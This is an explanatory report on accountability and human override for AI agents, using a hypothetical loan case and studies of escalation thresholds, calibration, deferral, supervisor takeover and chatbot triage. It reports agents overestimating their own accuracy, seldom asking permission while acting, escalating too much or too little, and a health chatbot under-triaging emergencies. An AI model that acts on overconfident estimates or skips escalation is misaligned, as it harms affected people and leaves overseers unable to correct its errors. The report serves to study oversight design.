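# AI agents in high-stakes decisions: accountability, escalation and human override

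## How an AI agent changes a chain of decisions

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal through tools or other systems, without a person directing each step. A lending program is an agent if it requests a borrower's bank statements, reads them, decides the application and emails the result, but not if it only predicts whether the borrower will repay. Organisations have begun to give agents work of this kind in medicine, lending, employment and industrial plants, where a mistake can harm someone's health or livelihood.

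High-stakes decisions usually come from a decision chain, the sequence of people and systems whose outputs together produce one decision about a person or a plant. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, divide the processing of an application into intake, verification, analysis, decision and notification, and note that a different person or system may handle each step. Each AI agent in the chain has a developer, which builds it, and a deployer, which uses it to make decisions. Sometimes one company is both.

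### One loan application, handled twice

In a hypothetical case, a woman applies to a bank for a loan to replace her van. A credit bureau, the data supplier in this chain, sends the bank her credit file, which mistakenly includes a default by somebody else with the same name. A scoring model calculates a score from the file, and the default lowers it. Software then compares the score with the bank's lending rules and shows a loan officer a recommendation to refuse. The officer also has the credit file, the payslips and the application form. He may notice that the default comes from a town where the applicant never lived, and phone her, or he may miss it and sign the refusal. The bank does not refuse the loan or send the letter until he signs.

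Now the bank gives the job to an agent. The agent fetches the file and the score, asks the applicant for a missing payslip, reads it, applies the lending rules, records a refusal in the bank's system and emails the applicant. The loan officer supervises a queue of cases. For each one he sees the outcome and a short reason the agent wrote, and he can open any case.

The wrong default enters both chains at the same point and lowers the score by the same amount, but the officer is less likely to catch it when an agent is used. With the recommending software, he had the evidence himself. The agent gives him only a summary, and nothing looks odd about "recent default, score below minimum". The refusal also now goes through unless he intervenes, whereas before it was held until he acted.

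An agent can also leave the officer less time to review each decision. Suppose he works eight hours a day and used to spend 20 minutes on each application, which makes 24 a day. If the agent decides 600 a day, he can spend 48 seconds reviewing each, or spend 20 minutes on each of 24 (4% of the total) and leave the other 576 unread. These figures are made up, but the time pressure is familiar. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column carried by The Straits Times, describes office agents that speed up work which people must still direct and review. It also cites an eight-month study of a US technology company where higher productivity came with fatigue and weaker decisions.

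Requiring an officer to approve a machine's recommendations does not make the older chain of decisions safe. The officer has the chance to use his own judgement, but he may not take it. If he signs every recommendation unread, his approval adds nothing. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong, makes this more likely.

Safin and Balta distinguish autonomy, which is how far a system works without human involvement, from agency, which is what it can see and affect. The word "agent" tends to conflate the two. They divide each into five levels. A system at the third level of agency can read outside sources but cannot change any record. At the fifth, it makes changes that are hard to undo, such as final submissions and payments. Whether an action can be undone depends on the action, not on who approved it, so a wrong refusal that the officer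 signed is as hard to take back as one that the agent sent. One remedy is what they call write staging, in which the agent may write only a draft that has no effect until someone releases it.

### How a person gets back into the chain

Escalation means that an agent hands a decision to a person instead of acting on its own conclusion. It differs from a checkpoint, which Safin and Balta define as a pause that occurs at the same step every time, however confident the agent is. In one of their examples, a public-sector organisation used an agent to sort incoming documents and email them to the right department. Its designers considered having an expert confirm every dispatch, but as the classifier improved they replaced that checkpoint with escalation, sending only low-confidence items to an expert. The people who received the emails could also correct misdirected items. A refused borrower is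 less able to catch an error, because she sees the refusal but may not know that a stranger's default is in her file.

The loan case also shows a weakness in escalation by confidence. Because the agent has a complete file and a low score, it may assign a high probability of being right to a wrong decision. An escalation threshold is the probability of being right below which an agent should escalate. It helps only where the agent's estimate of that probability is reasonably accurate.

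In an override, a person reverses, replaces or stops what an agent has decided or is doing. The person has to start it, so they must know that something is wrong and have both access to the controls and the authority to use them. A person may review each decision before it takes effect (prior review) or afterwards (retrospective review). The bank that replaced its recommending software with an agent moved from prior to retrospective review, perhaps without discussing the change. This may be tolerable for a loan, because the bank can reopen an application a week later, although the van may have been sold to another buyer by then. In hospital triage, however, the patient may die before anyone reviews the decision.

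Responsibility for a bad decision can involve both accountability and liability. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and bear its consequences. Liability is the legal duty to compensate or be penalised for harm. One can arise without the other. For example, a bank might pay compensation even though none of its staff can explain why it refused an application, and an officer might lose his job over a decision without owing the applicant anything.

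### Many hands, a gap, and a crumple zone

Suppose the applicant loses work because she has no van and asks who is responsible. Five parties contributed to the refusal, but none of them decided to refuse her. The credit bureau mixed up two people. The scoring company built a model that gives heavy weight to a single default. The agent's developer sold a system that does not compare addresses. A manager at the bank let the agent send refusals without review, and the officer left 576 cases unopened, including hers.

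In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described this pattern in government and called it the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute in many ways to a decision, it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible for it. Thompson thought that the usual solutions, blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole, distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask what each person caused and chose.

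That inquiry can go further than people tend to assume. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, applies it to the credit rating agencies in the financial crisis that began in 2007. Some of the agencies' analysts knew that they were giving high ratings to nearly worthless securities, and the banks that wanted the ratings were paying for them. Although nobody at an agency caused the whole crisis, individuals can be identified if the failure is described narrowly enough, for example as the approval of those ratings. Thompson concedes that the blame individuals fairly deserve still adds up to less than the harm. His remedy is to appoint particular people to oversee the structure and correct it, so that when it fails again everyone knows whose job it was. At the bank, this would mean putting a named person in charge of the rule that lets the agent refuse without review.

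Thompson's analysts could at least have known what they were doing. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) doubts that the same is true of people who build or run machines that learn. He starts from the principle that responsibility requires control: a person must know the relevant facts and be able to choose among alternatives. An ordinary machine comes with a manual that describes how it will behave. The operator is responsible for using it, and the manufacturer is responsible if it behaves differently from the manual. A learning machine breaks this arrangement because its behaviour depends partly on what it encounters after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines an elevator system that adapts to a building's traffic and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great expense. Nobody programmed that behaviour or could have predicted it. He concludes that,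 for a growing class of machine actions, no person has enough control to be justly held responsible, and he calls this the responsibility gap.

Adding a human supervisor may not help. Matthias argues that a person cannot supervise a machine that has better information than she has, or one that handles too many variables too quickly. His example is a system for diagnosing lung cancer in places that have no experienced pathologist, which he says nobody would need if an expert were available to check every result. The loan officer with 48 seconds per case is in much the same position. A bank that paid for 20 minutes of human attention per case would lose most of the agent's benefit.

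Part of Matthias's argument fits present-day agents poorly. He was most worried about machines that keep learning while they work, whereas an agent built on a language model often runs with fixed parameters between updates. Its deployer can test it on thousands of old applications before it goes live and rerun a disputed case afterwards. But good results on old applications do not guarantee good results on documents that nobody thought to test, and people cannot read the reason for a refusal from the parameters. The responsibility gap looks narrower than Matthias described, and it depends more on how much testing the deployer does.

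People can be blamed for a failure even when responsibility for it is unclear. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title term for people who take the blame for a system they had little power over. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash and protects the driver. In the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. They had no direct reading of the water level and relied on an indicator that misled them, but early headlines blamed human error. Elish finds a similar arrangement in the rules for aircraft autopilots, which count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, the pilot is the only part of the system that can be at fault. A bank could treat its AI agent the same way,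 counting it as sound as long as an officer had the chance to review its work.

Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, with a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, at the wheel. The criminal case ended after Elish wrote. WSIU's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that Vasquez received three years of supervised probation and that prosecutors declined to charge the company. The car's system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but did not correctly identify her or predict that she would enter its path. Uber had switched off the automatic emergency braking and relied on the driver to intervene.

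This looks only partly like a crumple zone, because Vasquez had a brake pedal and a duty to use it. According to the authorities, she was streaming a television programme and looking down; her lawyers said she was looking at a work messaging program. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, named her failure to watch the road as the main cause, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and ineffective oversight of its drivers among the contributing factors. The consequences were lopsided, since the investigators found fault with both the driver and the company but only the driver faced charges.

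Elish expects crumple zones where an accident becomes public at once and an operator was visibly present. She describes a case where none formed, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s that gave patients massive overdoses. The public learned of the accidents nearly two years after the first one, when inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the technicians could not have seen that the machine had malfunctioned. A wrongly refused loan does not make the news, so her theory predicts less about the bank than about a crash. She also limits her analysis to how people assign blame and leaves legal liability aside.

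### The objection that nothing is missing

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts the replies to Matthias into those that doubt responsibility gaps exist, those that accept them without much concern, and those that consider them a real worry. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* belongs to the first group because it disputes the assumption that technology creates such a gap.

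In the loan case, people gave the agent its goal. Someone at the bank chose the cut-off score, someone gave the agent permission to send refusals, and someone decided that one officer could oversee the whole queue. They could foresee refusals like this one, even if they did not foresee this particular case. Thompson argues that an executive can be responsible for a subordinate's lapse without having predicted that particular lapse, because some faults are common enough that any competent official should guard against them. Matthias partly concedes this when he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive elevators without properly warning of the dangers.

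So the disagreement is about what a person must have been able to foresee to be responsible for a harm. Matthias's responsibility gap exists if they must have been able to foresee the specific harm. If foreseeing the kind of harm is enough, most of the gap closes, at least for a deployer that knew how its agent could fail. This second standard seems better for organisations, because requiring foresight of the specific harm would reward a bank for learning as little as possible about the agent it uses.

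But closing the gap in this way brings back the problem of many hands, because different people in different companies made the choices about goals, permissions and deployment. *Uncovering the gap* reaches the related conclusion that gaps in individual responsibility for AI reduce to the problem of many hands, unless one accepts that a collective can itself be responsible. Answering for a policy also differs from answering for a case. The manager who approved the agent can defend its error rate over a year and still be unable to tell one applicant why she was turned down. That applicant needs somebody who can open the file, find the stranger's default and reverse the refusal, and making someone responsible for the original deployment does not provide that person.

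Any deployer, whether a bank, a hospital or a power plant, has three questions to settle before an agent starts work. The first is when the agent should hand a decision to a person. For a bank, a mismatch between the addresses in two documents may be a better trigger than the agent's own uncertainty. The second is who can override the agent, what evidence they will see, and whether they will have time to change the outcome. The third is who answers for the result, both to the person it affected and in court.

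## When to escalate: an experiment with eight language models

An agent needs to escalate some decisions so that a human can catch its mistakes, but escalating all of them would save nobody any work. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a rule for choosing between acting and escalating, then tests how eight language models make that choice.

Their rule compares two expected costs. Let p be the probability that the agent's decision is right. A right decision costs nothing, and a wrong one has an error cost. If the agent acts, the expected cost is (1 − p) × error cost. If it escalates, the cost is the reviewer's labour, whatever p is. The agent should therefore escalate when

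labour cost < (1 − p) × error cost,

which rearranges to

p < 1 − labour cost / error cost.

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold. If an officer's review of a loan costs the bank $50 and a wrong decision costs it $2,000, the threshold is 1 − 50/2,000, or 97.5%. An agent that is 96% likely to be right has an expected loss of $80 if it acts without review, so the bank should pay $50 for the review. At 99%, the expected loss is $20, which is less than the review costs.

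Only the ratio of the two costs matters. An error that costs 40 times as much as a review gives a threshold of 97.5%, and one that costs four times as much gives 75%. The cost of a review is fairly easy to find. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which applies a similar rule to content moderation, multiplies reviewers' time by their hourly rate. The cost of an error is harder to find. A bank, for example, knows what a bad loan costs it but may have no idea what a wrong refusal costs the applicant.

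The agent also has to estimate p, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises with any steady bias in that estimate. If the loan agent's estimate is three points too high, it acts whenever the true probability is above 94.5%. It then acts on an application at 95%, with an expected loss of $100, when a review would have cost $50. If the estimate is too low, the agent wastes the officer's time by escalating applications it should have decided itself.

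### The thresholds that models bring with them

The experiment used records of human decisions and behaviour. One dataset held 20,000 applications to LendingClub, a US online lender, half accepted and half rejected. Three others covered hotel bookings that guests kept or cancelled, Wikipedia comments that crowd-workers had or hadn't labelled toxic, and pairs of films that users had rated. A fifth dataset, about moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, served as a side check, and the models escalated most of those cases.

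Each trial had two turns. In the first, the model read a case and made a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether the lender approved the loan. The case came with a signal, a sentence giving the accuracy of a simple statistical model on cases of that type. For example, the signal might read "LendingClub approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700." In the second turn, the model saw its prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate. Because every model received the same evidence about p from the signal, differences in how often they escalated should mostly reflect their thresholds.

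DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju ran 250 cases for each condition. They fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates and found the accuracy at which the line crossed 50%, which they call the model's implicit threshold. The last column below uses their formula in reverse to calculate how serious an error would have to be to justify that threshold. This calculation is not from their paper.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Error cost that would justify it |
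|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 reviews |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 reviews |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 reviews |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 reviews |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A higher threshold means more escalation. (The paper's introduction has this reversed, but the formula and results match the table.) A threshold over 100% means the fitted line stays above 50% even where the signal indicates perfect accuracy.

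None of the eight models has a suitable threshold for the $2,000 loan. Six would act on applications they should escalate, and the other two would escalate applications they could safely decide. No threshold is wrong in itself, because the models weren't told what an error or a review cost. But a bank could change its escalation policy unintentionally by switching models. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano belong to the same family, yet their thresholds differ by 38 points. Neither size nor architecture predicted whether a model would lean toward acting or escalating.

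The thresholds are approximate. Several models' escalation rates went up and down as the signal's accuracy rose, and a straight line smooths over that.

### Teaching a model the rule

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to move two of the models, Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-5-mini, to a chosen threshold. They added a sentence saying that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, which makes the right threshold 75%. They scored escalating as correct when the signal's accuracy was below 75% and acting as correct when it was above.

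At baseline, Qwen made the correct choice in 62.0% of cases. This changed to 63.9% with the sentence stating the costs, 61.9% with extended reasoning, and 78.8% with both. GPT-5-mini went from 64.7% to 87.1% with both, and gained 11.1 points from the cost sentence alone. The introduction's claim that stating the costs has no effect by itself is therefore roughly true of Qwen but not of GPT-5-mini.

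These two models had the lowest thresholds of the eight, so they mostly needed to escalate more often. The experiment doesn't show whether the same sentence would make Llama 3.3 70B, which escalates too often, escalate less. The runs with extended reasoning also used only 50 cases per condition.

Fine-tuning worked much better. The training examples showed Qwen3.5-9B each step of the calculation, which was to read the accuracy from the signal, subtract it from one to get the error rate, multiply that by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result was above 1. Afterwards the model scored 100% in every test combination except hotel bookings with costs in dollars, where it scored 98.3%. It also scored 100% on the film data, which the training had left out.

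A perfect score here means the model can copy a number from its prompt and do the arithmetic. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the signal, accuracy fell to about 84%. The model still did the sums correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually somewhere between 75% and 85%. At very high or very low cost ratios, a made-up figure often leads to the right choice anyway. At a ratio of four, where the threshold falls in that range, the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. A bank's agent is seldom told its chance of being right, so it has to get p from somewhere else.

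### Whether an agent knows its chances

An agent is well calibrated if its decisions are right as often as it predicts, so that about 90% of those it gives a 90% chance are correct. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this indirectly, by finding the signal accuracy at which each model escalated as often as it did without a signal. If a model escalates 30% of loans without a signal, and also 30% when the signal gives an accuracy of 88%, they infer that its estimate of its own accuracy is 88%.

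By this measure the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. Their average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, estimating its accuracy at 80% when it was 78%. But it underestimated itself by 38 points in one loan condition and overestimated itself by 27 points in one condition with Wikipedia comments. Anyone who checked only the average would have missed both errors. The inference is shaky, though, since a model might escalate more without a signal simply because the prompt contains less information.

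Asking agents directly gives similar results. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 programming tasks, then had a second agent built on the same model review each solution and estimate the chance that it worked. The reviewing agents predicted success rates of 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex, 77% for Gemini 3 Pro and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5, but the actual rates were 35%, 22% and 27%. Newer models have since replaced all three, and programming differs from lending, so the size of the gap may be different for current models or for lending decisions.

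Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs gave the best calibration of the prompts Kaddour and colleagues tried, but it lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence in good and bad solutions by about the same amount. They got nearly perfect calibration for that model by rescaling its estimates to match the results. A deployer with good records could do the same, but rescaling can't help an agent tell its successes from its failures. GPT-5.2-Codex gave a working solution a higher estimate than a failed one in only 58% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. After rescaling, most of its estimates would be close to 35%, so with a threshold of 97.5% it would escalate practically everything.

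Training may help more. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded an agent when its confidence matched the outcome of the whole task, rather than the correctness of the current step. In ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents do chores with text commands, this cut the average gap between confidence and success from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent learned to recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail. It was worse at telling a good attempt at a task from a bad attempt at the same task, a skill closer to what the bank needs when hundreds of applications look alike.

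Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, studies the same problem theoretically. His agent updates its estimate of success while writing an answer, and hands the task over as soon as continuing looks more costly than handing over. He proves that the policy's excess cost depends on how well calibrated the estimate is, and identifies confident but wrong predictions as the failure that limits it. The stranger's default in the loan applicant's file would produce such a prediction.

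### Asking when nobody has posed the question

The second turn in *Act or Escalate?* explicitly asks the model whether to implement or escalate. In practice, an agent usually has to think of asking on its own. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) compared the two situations using ten newer models and 48 short office tasks, such as tidying files or moving a meeting. The models first judged a proposed action and could choose to ask for permission. They then received the same tasks with working tools, including one for asking the user a question.

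Every model asked less often when it was acting. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of its judgements and 4.2% of its tool runs. The two settings differed in several ways, and the tool setting never mentioned permission, so the study doesn't show what caused the drop. Still, the drop suggests that the thresholds in the table may overstate how often the same models would escalate as working agents.

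Agents may also fail to notice that they are missing information. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) withheld facts that agents needed for their tasks and gave them a tool for asking a person. The agents passed 75–89% of tasks within three tries when given all the facts, but 4–24% when they had to judge for themselves when to ask. Training improved the judgement of one mid-sized model, so the weakness isn't necessarily permanent.

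### What counts as a correct decision

Even a perfectly calibrated agent would estimate only its chance of being "correct" as its designers defined the term. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju define a correct prediction as one that matches the human's. This is reasonable for a film recommendation, because the agent is trying to predict the user's preference. For LendingClub, the agent is correct if it repeats the lender's decision. A past officer who saw the van buyer's file, with somebody else's default in it, would probably have refused her. An agent that also refused her would count as correct, as would one that reproduced an old bias against some group of borrowers.

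The rule also uses a single cost for all errors, although approving a bad borrower and refusing a good one do different kinds of harm. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) uses a separate cost for each kind of error, which produces separate thresholds. Suppose a bad loan costs the bank $2,000, a wrong refusal costs it $200 in lost interest, and a review costs $50. The agent then needs to be 97.5% sure before it approves but only 75% sure before it refuses, so many more refusals than approvals would go out without human review. If the bank also counted $1,800 of work that the applicant lost because she had no van, the threshold for refusals would rise to 97.5%. Someone has to decide whose losses count before anyone can use the formula.

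### A reviewer who makes mistakes

Human reviewers make mistakes. If their decisions are treated as correct by definition, the only downside of escalating is the time it takes them. The rule in *Act or Escalate?* has no term for reviewer error, so this report adds one below.

Let h be the probability that the reviewer decides an escalated case wrongly, and suppose his mistakes cost as much as the agent's. Escalating now costs labour cost + h × error cost. The agent should escalate when this is less than (1 − p) × error cost, or in other words when

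p < 1 − h − labour cost / error cost.

If the loan officer is wrong in 5% of the cases that reach him, the threshold falls from 97.5% to 92.5%. When the agent is 95% likely to be right about an application, acting has an expected cost of $100. Escalating costs $50 for the officer's time plus an expected $100 for his possible mistake. The agent would have escalated this case under the original rule, but the bank does better to let it decide.

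The value of h has to be estimated from the escalated cases. These are likely to be harder than average, so an officer's overall record may understate his error rate on them. That rate may also rise if the agent sends him more cases than he can read.

Computer scientists have long studied the idea behind this extension. In rejection learning, a classifier can decline to answer for a fixed penalty. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed a more general version, learning to defer, in which the decision to pass on a case also depends on how good the next decision-maker is at that kind of case. The paper gives the example of a model that screens for melanoma and often misses the kind without pigment. If it passes those patients to a doctor who misses that kind even more often, more patients go undiagnosed, so the model should keep those cases despite its uncertainty.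 For the same reason, the paper suggests that a model should defer less often on members of a group that the human reviewer treats unfairly.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020) prove in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that the most accurate policy is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. They note that one can add a cost for each consultation. If that cost is the labour cost divided by the error cost, their condition gives the threshold that includes h. Yu and colleagues get the same result when both kinds of error cost the same, and they describe the underlying comparison as standard.

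A single value of h is still a simplification. Madras and colleagues show that if the reviewer's expected loss is the same on every case, learning to defer reduces to rejection learning with a fixed penalty. An officer who is good at spotting mistaken identities but poor at judging self-employed income has a different expected loss on each, so each type of case should have its own threshold. Measuring the officer's error rate on each type requires records of cases where someone later established the right answer. Such records are scarce, and Madras and colleagues had to simulate their human decision-makers.

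In both papers, the expert may have information that the model lacks, which is often the reason for having a reviewer. A loan officer who sees only the agent's summary does not have this advantage, and the bank may have paid $50 for nothing. Whether the agent should escalate a case therefore depends partly on what it sends to the reviewer.

### Triggers that ignore confidence

Deployed agents seldom rely on a probability threshold alone. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, lists sensitive data and irreversible operations, as well as low confidence, as common reasons for an agent to stop and ask. *Think Before You Act* (2026) proposes requiring a person's confirmation for every irreversible action, even one that appears to comply with all the rules.

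In theory the threshold already covers such actions, because a mistake that nobody can undo has a higher error cost. But the formula becomes hard to use when that cost is very high. Suppose an error would cost $1 million and a review still costs $50. The threshold is then 99.995%, so the agent may act alone only if it would be wrong less than once in 20,000 similar decisions. To show this with 95% confidence, a deployer would need about 60,000 similar decisions without a single error. Few deployers have those records, and the calibration studies give no reason to take the agent's word for it. A rule that sends every such action to a person avoids the need for the estimate. (Write staging also lowers the threshold, because an error in a draft is cheaper to fix.)

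*DelegationBench* offers some support for writing these triggers down. Pochampally built pairs of tasks that were meant to differ in one respect, such as moving a file to the trash or deleting it permanently. Making the action irreversible reduced how often models chose to act by 16.7 to 63.3 percentage points, depending on the model. This range is rough because about half of the pairs on stakes and reversibility also changed something else. When a written policy settled whether to act or ask, the three models Pochampally tested scored between 97.3% and 100%, and their six errors were all unnecessary questions. Those cases were synthetic and fairly easy. Even so, a bank would be unwise to rely on the model to notice that a refusal is hard to reverse when it could write a rule instead.

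The check can also sit outside the model. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks forbidden actions, lets low-risk ones through, and sends the rest to a person. The gate sorts every action by whether anyone can undo it and how much damage it could do. Letting low-risk actions through matters because people who receive too many requests start approving them by reflex. In its customer guidance, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, similarly warns against applying the same oversight to everything. It also warns against approval steps with no timeout, which can leave an agent waiting indefinitely when no reviewer is available.

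Cases outside the agent's scope also need a trigger, because an agent's calibration holds, at best, for the kind of cases on which someone measured it. If a bank tested its agent on salaried borrowers, a 98% estimate for a fishing crew paid by the catch means very little. Yu and colleagues tried a mechanical version of this trigger in a system that predicts when the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. When a day's measurements were unlike the training data, their gate raised the estimated chance of error to at least 50%, which in most circumstances forces a review.

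When the system was moved to ten other river stations, the gate flagged every day. This was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten, but only on the assumption that reviewers never made mistakes and had unlimited time. The gate detected that the new rivers were unfamiliar but couldn't identify which days were risky, so reviewers had to judge every day themselves.

### Taking over and handing back

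The decisions discussed so far were independent of one another, but agents often work on one project for hours, and an early mistake can cause later ones. An agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file and then misread the result of that edit. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) ask when a supervisor should take over such a project and when to hand it back to the agent.

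They model errors with a Hawkes process. At any moment, the expected rate of incidents is a baseline plus a contribution from each past incident, and the contributions shrink with time. They checked whether this describes real agents using logs of coding agents and runs of a benchmark with multi-step tasks. In both, a model that included earlier incidents predicted later ones better than a model that didn't. They call these analyses exploratory, and the test portion of the coding logs contained only 52 incidents.

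They used a simulation to study the supervision problem itself. At any time, either the agent works on the project alone or a person directs the work with the agent's help. The second mode costs more but allows closer checking. They trained a policy to choose how hard to check and how urgently to switch modes, with a penalty for each switch. This policy did better than leaving either the agent or the person in charge throughout.

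The policy became more likely to take over after incidents during autonomous work. While the person was in charge and nothing went wrong, it gradually reduced checking and became more likely to hand the project back. Under this model, a supervisor who has just fixed a run of errors shouldn't return control as soon as the work looks sound again, because the recent errors still raise the chance of more. By the same logic, a loan officer who finds two misread payslips in an hour has reason to hold the agent's next refusals, regardless of the confidence the agent assigns to them.

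The amount of human supervision needed depends heavily on how strongly one error leads to another. In simulations that began with the agent in charge, a person directed the work 46.4% of the time at the baseline setting. That share fell to 0.9% when Yan and colleagues halved the strength of this effect, and rose to 73.6% when they increased it by half. A deployer would have to estimate the strength of the effect from its own incident records before it could use the model to choose a level of supervision.

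Yan and colleagues also assume that the supervisor sees each incident as soon as it happens. In programming this can be nearly true, because a failed command shows up at once. But a wrongly refused borrower may not complain for weeks, if at all, and until then the officer sees no error in the agent's record. The model also leaves out emergencies. Its policy sets the probability of a handover at each moment, but Yan and colleagues note that a critical incident may call for an immediate override.

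## Emergency triage by AI, with and without a nurse

Triage sorts patients by how urgently they need care. In a US emergency department, a nurse usually does it within minutes of a patient's arrival. ACEP Now (2023), a magazine for emergency physicians, describes triage as the first critical decision of the visit. The most common US scale, the Emergency Severity Index, runs from level 1 (an immediate threat to life) to level 5 (a minor complaint).

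Under-triage means rating a patient's condition as less urgent than it is, and over-triage means rating it as more urgent. An under-triaged patient may miss treatment that would have saved her life. Over-triage mostly wastes staff time and beds, but in a crowded department it also makes other patients wait longer. Nurses make both mistakes. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses chose the same triage level as a physician for 53.1% of children, compared with 76.1% for ChatGPT 4o and 47.0% for Grok 3.

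In emergency triage, a chatbot can advise a patient at home, or a tool can suggest an urgency level to a nurse, who accepts or overrides it. Unlike the prescribing systems that Utah is trying out, neither takes actions itself, so neither is strictly an agent. But when a chatbot advises a patient to stay at home, the patient can follow that advice before anyone else has seen it.

### A chatbot that advises the patient

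OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, partly to advise people how urgently to see a clinician. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. The chatbot chose one of four levels of urgency: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians set the right answers beforehand, accepting either of two neighbouring levels for half of the 60 versions.

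ChatGPT Health received each vignette 16 times, with changes to the patient's race and sex, what friends or family had said, and obstacles such as a lack of insurance, for a total of 960 responses. It under-triaged clear emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (52%), each time advising a visit within 24–48 hours. It over-triaged minor complaints in 83 of 128 responses (65%), mostly by one level and never to the emergency department. It did best on cases of intermediate urgency, with 93% of responses correct for patients who needed to see a doctor within weeks.

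All 64 emergency responses concerned two conditions: an asthma attack that continued after four uses of an inhaler, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes in which acid builds up in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In one explanation, the chatbot listed raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing breathing, then discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. The five ketoacidosis misses all came from the version with laboratory results, whereas the chatbot sent that patient to hospital all 16 times when given only the symptoms.

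Ramaswamy and colleagues also ran 128 trials on four textbook emergencies, such as stroke and meningitis, and found no under-triage. Including those trials would lower the miss rate from 52% to 17% (33 of 192). The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general. It points to a narrower weakness in triaging conditions that are dangerous because of how they are likely to progress.

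Remarks from friends or family changed the advice in borderline cases, where the recommended level shifted in 13.3% of responses with such a remark and 3.3% without. Nearly all the shifted answers were still acceptable. Obstacles to getting care, race and sex made no significant difference, but the estimate for race was too imprecise to rule out a gap of 14 percentage points in under-triage between Black and white patients.

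ChatGPT Health also escalates automatically by showing a banner that links to a suicide and crisis line. One vignette described a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette gave only his symptoms, but in none when it added normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on the danger. It appeared for only four of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, and more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for those who had. Escalation triggers therefore need testing even when they don't depend on the model's confidence.

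The version tested ran on GPT-5-mini, which had the lowest escalation threshold in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiment. That may be a coincidence, since assigning a triage level is a different task from deciding whether to escalate.

### How much of the failure came from the test

Ramaswamy and colleagues' prompt required a single-letter answer and ruled out clarifying questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues argue in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) that conditions like these account for much of the measured error. They tested six other models on only the plain version of each of the 60 vignettes, which leaves out remarks from friends and obstacles to care.

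With the original prompt, the models under-triaged the emergencies in 8 of 48 responses (17%), all for the asthma attack without test results. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues rewrote the vignettes in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, the rate rose to 50%. When they kept the patient's words but asked for a single letter, the rate was 21%.

The 50% figure is less alarming than it looks. In the ketoacidosis case without laboratory results, the typical free answer was to check glucose and ketones immediately, see a doctor that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't measure them. The two language models that scored the answers counted only the main recommendation, so they often put this advice in the 24–48 hour category. A physician who reviewed a sample without seeing those scores rated such answers as safe, and also doubted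 that the asthma patient clearly needed the emergency department.

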